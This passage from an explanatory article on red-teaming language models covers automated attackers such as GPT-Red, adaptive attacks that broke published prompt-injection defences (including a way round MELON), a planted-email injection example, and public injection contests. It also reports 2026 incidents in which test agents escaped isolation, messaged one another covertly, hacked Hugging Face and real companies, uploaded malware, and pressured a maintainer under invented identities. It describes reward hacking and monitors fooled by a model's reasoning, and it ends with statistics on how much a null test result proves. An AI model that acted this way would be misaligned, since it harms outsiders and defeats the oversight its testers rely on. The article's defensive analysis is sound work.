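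Gradient attacks work very well against image classifiers because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter and measure whether that helps the attack. Words can't be adjusted by such small amounts, and Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable. They generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

In one such method, another model guides the search for attacks by rewriting promising attempts, and a critic scores and comments on the results. The testers need no access to the target's internals. Nasr and colleagues' version sorts attempts by type and keeps the best of each, so that one successful type doesn't crowd out the rest.

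In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) of Microsoft have a coding agent rewrite the program that generates the attacks. After each change the program runs for five minutes, and the agent keeps the change only if the score improves. They compared three versions of the agent over 30 rounds against GPT-4.1. When the agent could only adjust numerical settings, its attacks succeeded 46 per cent of the time on average in the later rounds. This rose to 64 per cent when it could add new attack templates, and to 79 per cent when it could rewrite anything. Producing two sets of 200 attack prompts took about 15 hours and cost $116, so a real attacker would not need a large budget.

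Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker the description of each defence from the paper that proposed it. In each session, the attacker had five tries and received the target's reply and a score after each one. It went through 32 sessions per test case, and the training made it more likely to repeat the approaches that scored best. This training takes a lot of computation, but *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) notes that a trained attacker can produce new attacks with little computation.

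### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI has taken this approach furthest. By December 2025 it was using reinforcement learning to find attacks on the agent in its web browser (OpenAI, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). In July 2026 it announced GPT-Red, a model built mainly to find prompt injections. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used roughly as much computing as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026).

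The threat model assumes an outsider who controls a small part of what an agent reads. For example, if an agent has to make slides from downloaded market reports, GPT-Red can alter one of the reports but not the file that holds the user's standing instructions for the agent. GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the report's original text. The attack might be designed to make the agent leak simulated private data, run untrusted code or delete a directory.

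GPT-Red can also test an attack before using it. It writes a draft to a file and calls a tool that places the draft in the report and runs the defending model. The tool returns a record of what the defender did, comments from judges and often the probabilities the defender assigned to each token. GPT-Red can then edit the draft and try again, or write a program that tests many variants. In an experiment with an earlier attacker, revising one attack in this way succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts.

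The attacker and the defenders train together, a method called self-play. Each round has seven steps:

1. The training system picks a task, a set of files and a defending model.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what it must achieve, and gives the attacker the information that the threat model allows.
3. The attacker rehearses and submits a final attack. The system discards the rehearsals.
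4. The system checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns no reward.
5. It inserts a valid attack in the chosen place, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. It rewards the attacker if the attack achieved its goal, and the defender if it resisted and finished the original task.
7. It updates both models.

The fourth step is necessary because an attacker trained for reward will cheat if it can, for example by changing parts of the conversation that no outsider could reach. Programs and language models check each attack against the rules, which may limit the attack's length or require it to match the format of a normal tool response. In exercises where GPT-Red tries to get forbidden content, the checks also reject attacks that already contain the content and only ask for a translation, because they would score well without giving anyone new information.

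Rewarding the defender for finishing its task matters just as much. Otherwise it could learn to avoid injections by ignoring every document it reads, which would make it useless for making slides.

Early in training, the attacker told the target to ignore its instructions. Later it learned to write text that resembled the target's reasoning, so that the target treated a planted instruction as something it had already decided to do. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 per cent of a set of these attacks.

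GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office and takes messages from customers. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as an administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100, offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

### GPT-Red against human testers

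OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on a copy of a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, where the attack is hidden in content that an agent reads. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and the human testers in 13 per cent.

GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote a single attack without rehearsing. It did much better with the rehearsal tool, so some of GPT-Red's lead comes from practising on the target. GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 when both had the tool, so its training helped too.

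The human figure is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's announcement calls the two numbers shares of scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues call them average attack success rates. If 13 per cent is the success rate of individual human attacks, a group of people could still break most scenarios, because ten independent attacks would have a 75 per cent chance of at least one success.

Wallace and colleagues warn that GPT-Red isn't always better than people, who may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. The comparison couldn't measure this ability because the scenarios and goals were fixed in advance, whereas a real test includes deciding where to look.

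### Limited transfer to new goals

The competition scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but they still involved prompt injection, which it had trained on extensively. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA tested whether an attacker could handle goals it had never trained on. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, they trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on a range of goals described in plain language. A larger model wrote specific examples of each goal, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for judging the replies.

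| Attacker | Success on familiar goals | Success on unfamiliar goals |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.89% | 20.87% |
| After training | 85% | 29.35% |

Training improved the attacker's results by about 51 percentage points on familiar goals but only about 8 on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to the goals it had practised. Another version reached 37.8 per cent on the unfamiliar goals, although it had not done best in validation.

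Poor transfer explains only part of the fall from 85 to 29.35 per cent, because a language model judged the familiar goals using the rubrics, while fixed programs judged the unfamiliar ones by looking for particular signs. For some unfamiliar goals, the larger model also changed the goal so much when writing the examples that the program was checking for something else, so every attacker scored zero.

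The untrained model gives a rough way to allow for this. Its success rate fell by 38 per cent between the two columns, although it had not been trained on either set of goals. If the trained model's rate had fallen by the same proportion, it would have been about 52 per cent. The actual rate was 23 points lower, and limited transfer is the most likely explanation for this gap. For some goals, performance on unfamiliar tasks also peaked early in training and then got worse, a typical sign that a model is learning its training tasks too narrowly.

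GPT-Red is a much larger model with much more varied training, so it may transfer better. But Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training on images, long conversations and attempts to obtain forbidden content. If GPT-Red finds no successful attacks in one of those areas, that is weaker evidence of safety than if it finds no successful prompt injections.

### Why fixed attack sets overstate safety

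Many developers test a defence with a published list of attacks. Those attacks worked on some earlier model, and anyone designing a new defence can study them or train on them. A real attacker can study the defence and write an attack that isn't on the list.

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

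| Type of defence | Example | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Repeat the user's request after any outside text | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 96% |
| A filter | A separate model that looks for suspicious text | 71% for one filter, over 90% for three others |
| A hidden check | MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a different task | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

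MetaSecAlign's developers reported that a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time. On the same kind of task, attacks that could adapt succeeded 96 per cent of the time, so the low figure came from the choice of attacks.

MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, to summarize the outside text. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction to take it probably came from the outside text and not from the user. An attacker who knows this can evade the defence by writing an injection that tells the agent to behave differently when it is summarizing. Attacks found without this knowledge still worked 76 per cent of the time, so keeping the method secret would not have helped much.

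Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat all 40 challenges. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while at least one person succeeded in each case. These results do not necessarily contradict GPT-Red's large lead over human testers, because they compare an older search program with the combined efforts of hundreds of people, and the attackers faced different defences.

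Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not measure how much the attacks needed. Their results therefore show that the defences can be broken, but not how many criminals would manage it. AISI's measure of how many hours a jailbreak takes gives a better idea of how many would. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a larger defence, because filters stop some unsophisticated attacks. A fixed set of attacks is also useful for checking that an old weakness hasn't returned after an update.

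### Attacks that fool the judge

A human tester will usually notice when grading software marks a harmless reply as a success, but an automated attacker has only the score to go on. Suppose the software wrongly marks 1 per cent of harmless replies as harmful, and its mistakes are independent. An attacker that makes 100 attempts on a perfectly safe model then has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false success. The problem gets worse if the attacker learns what triggers the mistakes, because it can then trigger more of them.

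Nasr and colleagues found that an automated attacker exploited its scoring when they tested a defence called StruQ. The attacker was supposed to make the target model say a certain phrase instead of doing its task, and the score measured how likely the target was to say it. The attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised the score because language models tend to continue a repeated pattern, but this revealed almost nothing about the defence. The team therefore checked by hand that the attacks it reported did not exploit the scoring.

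Attackers in OpenAI's self-play experiments also found loopholes. In one exercise, the target had to avoid emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program that checked the reply counted the Chinese characters as a violation, though most people would say the target had done nothing wrong.

Better grading instructions can remove many such mistakes. Gautam and colleagues used three models from different companies as judges and counted an attack as successful if at least two agreed. They compared the verdicts with 1,100 human labels. With the first set of instructions, the human labels confirmed only 66.5 per cent of the replies that the judges called harmful, largely because the judges objected to any reply that engaged with a dangerous topic. New instructions asked whether the reply would actually help someone do harm, and the figure rose to 91.3 per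 cent. However, the judges caught slightly fewer of the harmful replies, 86 per cent instead of 90.6.

The same judges guided the search and scored the final attacks, so the results may include attacks that exploit the judges' remaining mistakes.

### Repeating one successful attack

Rewarding an attacker for each success does not encourage it to find a second method once it has a reliable one. For this reason, the word "invisible" came to dominate the questions generated by Perez and colleagues' attacker in 2022. They had tried to prevent such repetition by penalizing the attacker for moving too far from its original way of writing. A stronger penalty made the questions more varied but led to fewer offensive replies.

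Researchers can also reward variety directly. When Padmakumar and colleagues did this, some runs produced an attacker that was both more varied and more successful on unfamiliar goals. But the reward also made training less stable, and other runs produced a very poor attacker.

When OpenAI's attacker trained against a single defender, it often settled on one narrow style of attack. Wallace and colleagues then trained it against many defenders with different strengths, so that no one style would work on all of them. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. This approach depends on the defenders being different, because the attacker can exploit a weakness they all share every time and never has to find another.

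### Grading a model with the attacker that trained it

OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and then used GPT-Red to measure how well the training had worked. This training could teach GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red in particular, so Wallace and colleagues kept some material out of it. They trained on the weaker half of a collection of attacks and tested on the stronger half. They also held back several datasets and all the tasks in which an agent writes software.

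| Test of GPT-5.6 | Failures |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which come from the user's side of a chat | 0.05% |
| New GPT-Red attacks on the copy of the 2025 competition | Under 4% |
| Stronger attacks, datasets and software tasks kept out of training | From 11% to just under 50%, depending on the test |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | None |

GPT-5.6 is harder to attack than earlier models. It resisted 95.9 per cent of the attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.1. OpenAI says that the model's ordinary abilities did not suffer and that it did not start refusing legitimate requests. But the 0.05 per cent failure rate alone gives far too optimistic a picture, since the model failed much more often on some of the material kept out of its training.

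The perfect score on human attacks is limited evidence of GPT-5.6's robustness, because people wrote those attacks for models available in 2025 and could not adapt them to it.

GPT-Red could adapt to some extent, because it could practice on GPT-5.6 before submitting an attack. But it had finished its own training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks, whereas a real attacker can study a model after its release. A harder test would be to train GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6 and see whether it finds new attacks. In one respect the published tests were harder on GPT-5.6 than real use, because at least the competition test left out the safeguards that surround the model in OpenAI's products.

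Even an attacker with further training might have the same blind spots as its target. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 was trained on the attacks GPT-Red found, so a kind of attack that GPT-Red never produced could be missing from both the training and the test. OpenAI says it will keep using human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers exactly how the defences work, so that they can focus on attacks that nobody has trained the model to resist.

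## Testing AI agents, and keeping the test contained

GPT-Red mostly attacks AI agents, which can do harm without writing anything objectionable, so testers have to check what the agents do as well as what they write.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the attack in a web page, a file or a product review that the agent reads, rather than sending it to the agent directly. Test runs can also be too long for a tester to watch throughout. In 2026 several of Anthropic's models attacked real companies during tests, in runs that Anthropic says involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An agent can go wrong in the first hour of such a run and carry on until the next day.

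### From a planted sentence to a wrong action

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The assistant uses its email tool to retrieve the inbox, which contains a message about a contract deadline and another that looks like ordinary marketing. An attacker wrote the marketing message and included instructions for the assistant to mark the contract message as read and leave it out of the summary.

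If the model follows the planted instruction, it calls the email tool again to mark the contract message as read. It then gives the user a summary of everything else, so the user sees nothing wrong and misses the deadline.

Such an attack must pass two checks to count as a success. First, a program checks whether the agent made the tool call that marks the contract message as read. This check is almost as clear-cut as the subverter's on Multics, because the agent either made the call or didn't. A language model then scores the summary from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it conceals what happened, and the attack needs more than 7 on each. If the agent marks the message as read but tells the user, it has still done something wrong, but the attack doesn't count because the user can undo the damage.

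### Two public contests

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which anyone can attack agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The agents had simulated tools and explicit rules, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Some participants talked to the agent directly, for example to get another patient's medical records. Others planted instructions in data that the agent would read, such as a log file. Automated judges gave the first verdict, and experts from the British and American government institutes settled appeals.

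Dziemian and colleagues report on a later contest that allowed only indirect attacks and usually required them to stay hidden from the user. The contest covered agents that use tools such as email, agents that write software, and agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard.

| | Agent contest, spring 2025 | Indirect injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
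| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | About 3.4 | About 3.2 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the first contest, every model failed at least once on every kind of behaviour the organizers targeted. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time and direct ones 5.7 per cent. (Both figures exceed the 3.4 per cent in the table, probably because they are shares of sessions and one session can include many attempts.) The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent. Participants chose their own methods, so this was not a controlled experiment, but indirect attacks succeeded more often in all three categories where they tried both.

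In the second contest, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lower rate still meant about 60 successes in some 12,000 attempts. Attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results against Claude Opus 4.5, and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew which tool call to trigger, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess. But a real attacker might be able to follow up after the agent's first response. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. When the team later reran successful attacks on one model, Kimi K2, 35 per cent worked without reasoning and 30 per cent with it.

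The number of successes is also a poor measure of the number of separate weaknesses. The organizers removed exact duplicates, but they counted an attack again if a few words were changed. One template, slightly adapted each time, produced 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models.

The team reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, never worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore learn very little if the attacks fail. The organizers chose to publish 95 attacks on Qwen that worked on none of the closed models, which made them safer to release but not much use for testing those models. Developers received the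 attacks on their own models, and the British and American institutes received the full set.

Several companies whose models were tested also sponsored the contests, and some of their employees are among Dziemian's co-authors. This gives the companies some influence over the scenarios. But participants earned money by breaking models and couldn't tell which company's model they were attacking, which makes it hard to favour any company.

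The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Gray Swan held further rounds up to August 2026. Reflection, the developer that published the report, has also co-sponsored a three-week bounty for indirect injections against production agents. Reflection calls the bounty the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, though this is a sponsor's description. Testing production agents does address a limitation of the earlier contests, because customers use a model together with the software around it.

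### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often an attacker using prompt injection compromised a model within 15 attacks. The rate ranged from 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model.

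These figures depend heavily on the limit of 15 attacks. If each batch of 15 independently had a 2.3 per cent chance of success against Gemini 4 Argon, an attacker with 150 tries would succeed about 21 per cent of the time (1 − 0.977<sup>10</sup>). The true figure could be lower if the model resists every attack in most scenarios, or higher if the attacker learns from failures. The scores also can't be compared with the contest results, which are rates per attempt.

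The tracker also measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. A buyer who looked only at prompt injection might assume that Google's models were the safest overall.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. This is better than having only the developers' own numbers, but the company isn't fully independent. Developers it ranks have sponsored its contests, and it built 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's own model came last for prompt injection, so that ranking shows no obvious favouritism.

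### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The agents in the 2025 contest used simulated tools, so a mistaken payment moved no money. Tests of hacking ability are more dangerous. In a common type, called capture the flag, an agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. Developers usually switch off the safeguards that customers get, as they do in other capability tests. During 2026, agents in such tests at three organizations attacked outsiders.

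In July, OpenAI was running a very difficult set of these exercises, mostly with a research model it never planned to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but their machines could reach a shared service for installing software, which was connected to the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service, used it to get online, and left messages there for one another. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to the exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as a "warning shot".

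The exercises contributed to the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and tried riskier methods the longer they worked. Many had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but had read online that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

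In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled an outage of the software service in early July did not realize what this meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and its staff made the connection the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

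OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident, but only the period from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Their review therefore covers the attack but not the weeks of missed warnings before it.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but OpenAI knew about this incident when it improved its monitoring, and the monitors might take longer to detect a different kind of incident.

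OpenAI now requires this monitoring in every tool-using evaluation of a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to stop the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also separating its test machines more strictly and training models to report an impossible task instead of continuing to attempt it. It paused some training while it made changes.

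### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations.

The models were told that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, so the models could reach real systems without having to escape. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were in bounds. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web domain, and the model attacked the real company after having trouble reaching the fictional one. In another, a model uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software,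 and 15 real systems installed it during the hour or so it was available.

Nobody noticed any of this for up to three months. The two organizations that Anthropic initially managed to contact hadn't detected the break-ins either. Reading a sample of the records would probably not have helped, because only six of the 141,006 runs were bad. A tester who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing even one of the six.

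The review also missed an incident, because the AI agent used to find the relevant records overlooked some of them. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found this fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, since Claude had apparently taken the real systems for part of the exercise. It later withdrew much of that explanation. When its researchers replayed the package incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Opus 4.7, which had attacked the company with the matching name, went ahead much less often when the researchers added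 clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Clear instructions about what is in bounds are therefore useful, but testers can't rely on them to contain every model.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review. It has since added live monitors that can block an action, and requirements that outside partners must meet before they run an unreleased model without cyber safeguards. It also tests new models on an exercise whose only solution is out of bounds. In that exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time.

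One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the package incident. The reasoning repeatedly described the real systems as simulated, and the monitor accepted this. Testers therefore also need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's account, such as a log of the outside addresses the machine contacted.

### AISI's test on the live internet

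On 28 July, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* explains that the institute wanted them to find and use their own tools, as a real attacker would. It had also switched off the filters that normally block misuse. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran the evaluation 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

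In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's conclusion that, as far as it knows, nobody came to real-world harm. That was partly because of the reviewer, who had not agreed to take part in a test.

The tests began four days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, so AISI had some warning of what agents might do online. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI is adding real-time monitoring and finer control over network connections to future evaluations. AISI has also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests.

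### Realism against containment

Realistic tests are useful because an agent that can't download tools may look less capable than it is, and a developer might then release it with safeguards that are too weak. For similar reasons, European banks let red teams attack their live systems. But those banks have agreed to the attack, and each has a control team that can halt it. Hugging Face and the open-source maintainer had not agreed to any attack, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic was watching closely enough to step in.

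Testers can avoid this by simulating the outsiders as well. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after its July incident, AISI recreated the evaluation as a simulation so that Mythos 5 could attack the simulated people it came across without endangering anyone.

Anthropic raises the concern that an agent in a simulation could work out that its victims aren't real. In its own replications, the newer models did harm only after stating that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning calls the situation unreal, and their case is fairly strong. In their simulation, Mythos 5 often called its targets simulated and gave invalid reasons for this, just as it had with the real developers. It also frequently attacked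 in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

A model that makes the same excuse in simulated and real settings can't be cleared just because a test was simulated. It is less certain whether a model would attack real targets as often as simulated ones, and nobody could measure this safely.

Some tests may still need a live connection, and even simulated tests depend on isolation, so testers have to try to break the containment before they put an agent inside it. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped, and OpenAI now uses its own models to attack its isolation continuously. The simplest check is to try to contact an outside address from the test machine before each run. This would have exposed Anthropic's open connection, but it would not have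 been enough at OpenAI, where the route to the internet opened only after the agents found flaws in the software service.

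## How much a test result proves

If Anthropic had done only 1,000 test runs instead of 141,006, it would probably have seen no break-ins. Many failure rates can produce a null result like this, but high rates are much less likely to, and testers can rule some out with a short calculation.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Testers usually look for the value of p at which this would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

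(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, testers who see no failures in n trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. This means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than 5 per cent of such campaigns would find no failures. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

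AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful reply to any of them, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/520, or 0.58 per cent. The developer can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 but not one of 1 in 1,000, because a model with that rate would still pass all 520 prompts 59 per cent of the time.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends that developers publish this limit with every null result, since doing so takes no extra effort. Her preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and tests.

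The prompts in a test set are rarely independent, because many are rewordings of one another. Suppose the 520 prompts come in groups of ten, and the replies within a group have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The set is then equivalent to about 274 independent prompts, and the limit rises to 1.1 per cent. Kaur treats this correction as a rough approximation.

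The limit also holds only for inputs like the ones in the test. One researcher compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another over three times as much as they resembled the messages. The difference is partly by design, because most users aren't attacking the model. Real attacks would be a better comparison, but she knows of no large public collection of them.

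### How far a driverless car must drive

In 2013 American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they are at least as safe. The rule of three gives 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

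That distance assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. If the fleet's death rate were similar to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet, and about 96 people would die over that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet matches the injury rate of human drivers.

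These distances apply only if the car stays the same. If its maker updates the software after 200 million miles, those miles are evidence about the new version only to the extent that the update introduced no new faults. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and that developers need other methods. Feng and colleagues later used two such methods, simulated traffic and importance sampling. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road.

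### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft control software has to meet a much stricter standard than a car driver does. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli in the early 1990s, considers a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Software that just meets this requirement fails once every 10 billion hours on average, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate reliably.

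Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. Some repairs helped far more than others, but a trend line fitted to the results drops by about three quarters with each repair. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But the later bugs would appear so rarely that, at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

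Another idea was to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority answer. The system then gives a wrong answer only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the system fails about 3 times in a trillion runs (3 × 0.000001<sup>2</sup>).

Programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, however, so their mistakes may coincide. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more coinciding failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Their versions were fairly unreliable, failing about 7 times in 10,000 runs on average. Better programs might fail more independently, but checking this would take as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli give an example in which two versions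 fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years without seeing this happen, assume independence, and calculate a failure rate about 300 times too low.

The argument applies to systems that respond to the world many times a second. If a system gets only one input a day and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, they could observe a failure after about 1.3 years on average, even with the same strict requirement. For faster systems, engineers must either accept a weaker claim or stop relying on measurement. Aviation authorities mostly judge flight software by how its makers specified, reviewed and tested it, rather than by measured reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood also concludes that people can claim only relatively modest reliability on scientific grounds.

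### One failure in 100,000 conversations

A chatbot's customers will have far more conversations with it than its testers do, even though the developer can run thousands of copies of the model at once. Suppose the model gives a seriously harmful reply in one conversation in 100,000. Testers who run 10,000 conversations have about a 90 per cent chance (0.99999<sup>10,000</sup>) of seeing no harmful reply. If customers then have 100 million similar conversations, the model will give about 1,000 harmful replies.

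If 10,000 tests produce no harmful replies, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of such replies at about 3 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. That rate would still mean 30,000 harmful replies in 100 million conversations. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, there would be about 1,000, and the developer would need about 300,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. The acceptable number depends on the harm. A developer might accept 1,000 rude replies but find even one set of working instructions for a biological weapon unacceptable.

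OpenAI estimates how often its models misbehave by running them on prompts that resemble real use, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this method becomes less informative as the behaviour gets rarer.

### Forecasting the worst query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) shows how to get more information from a small test. A model's replies vary, so every query has some probability of producing a given harmful reply, which the paper calls the query's elicitation probability. A tester who records only refusals can't distinguish a query that would produce the harmful reply once in 50 attempts from one that would do so once in a million, because the model may refuse both on the first try.

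The team measures the elicitation probability of each query in a test set and looks at how the highest values grow as the set gets larger. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests that for large n

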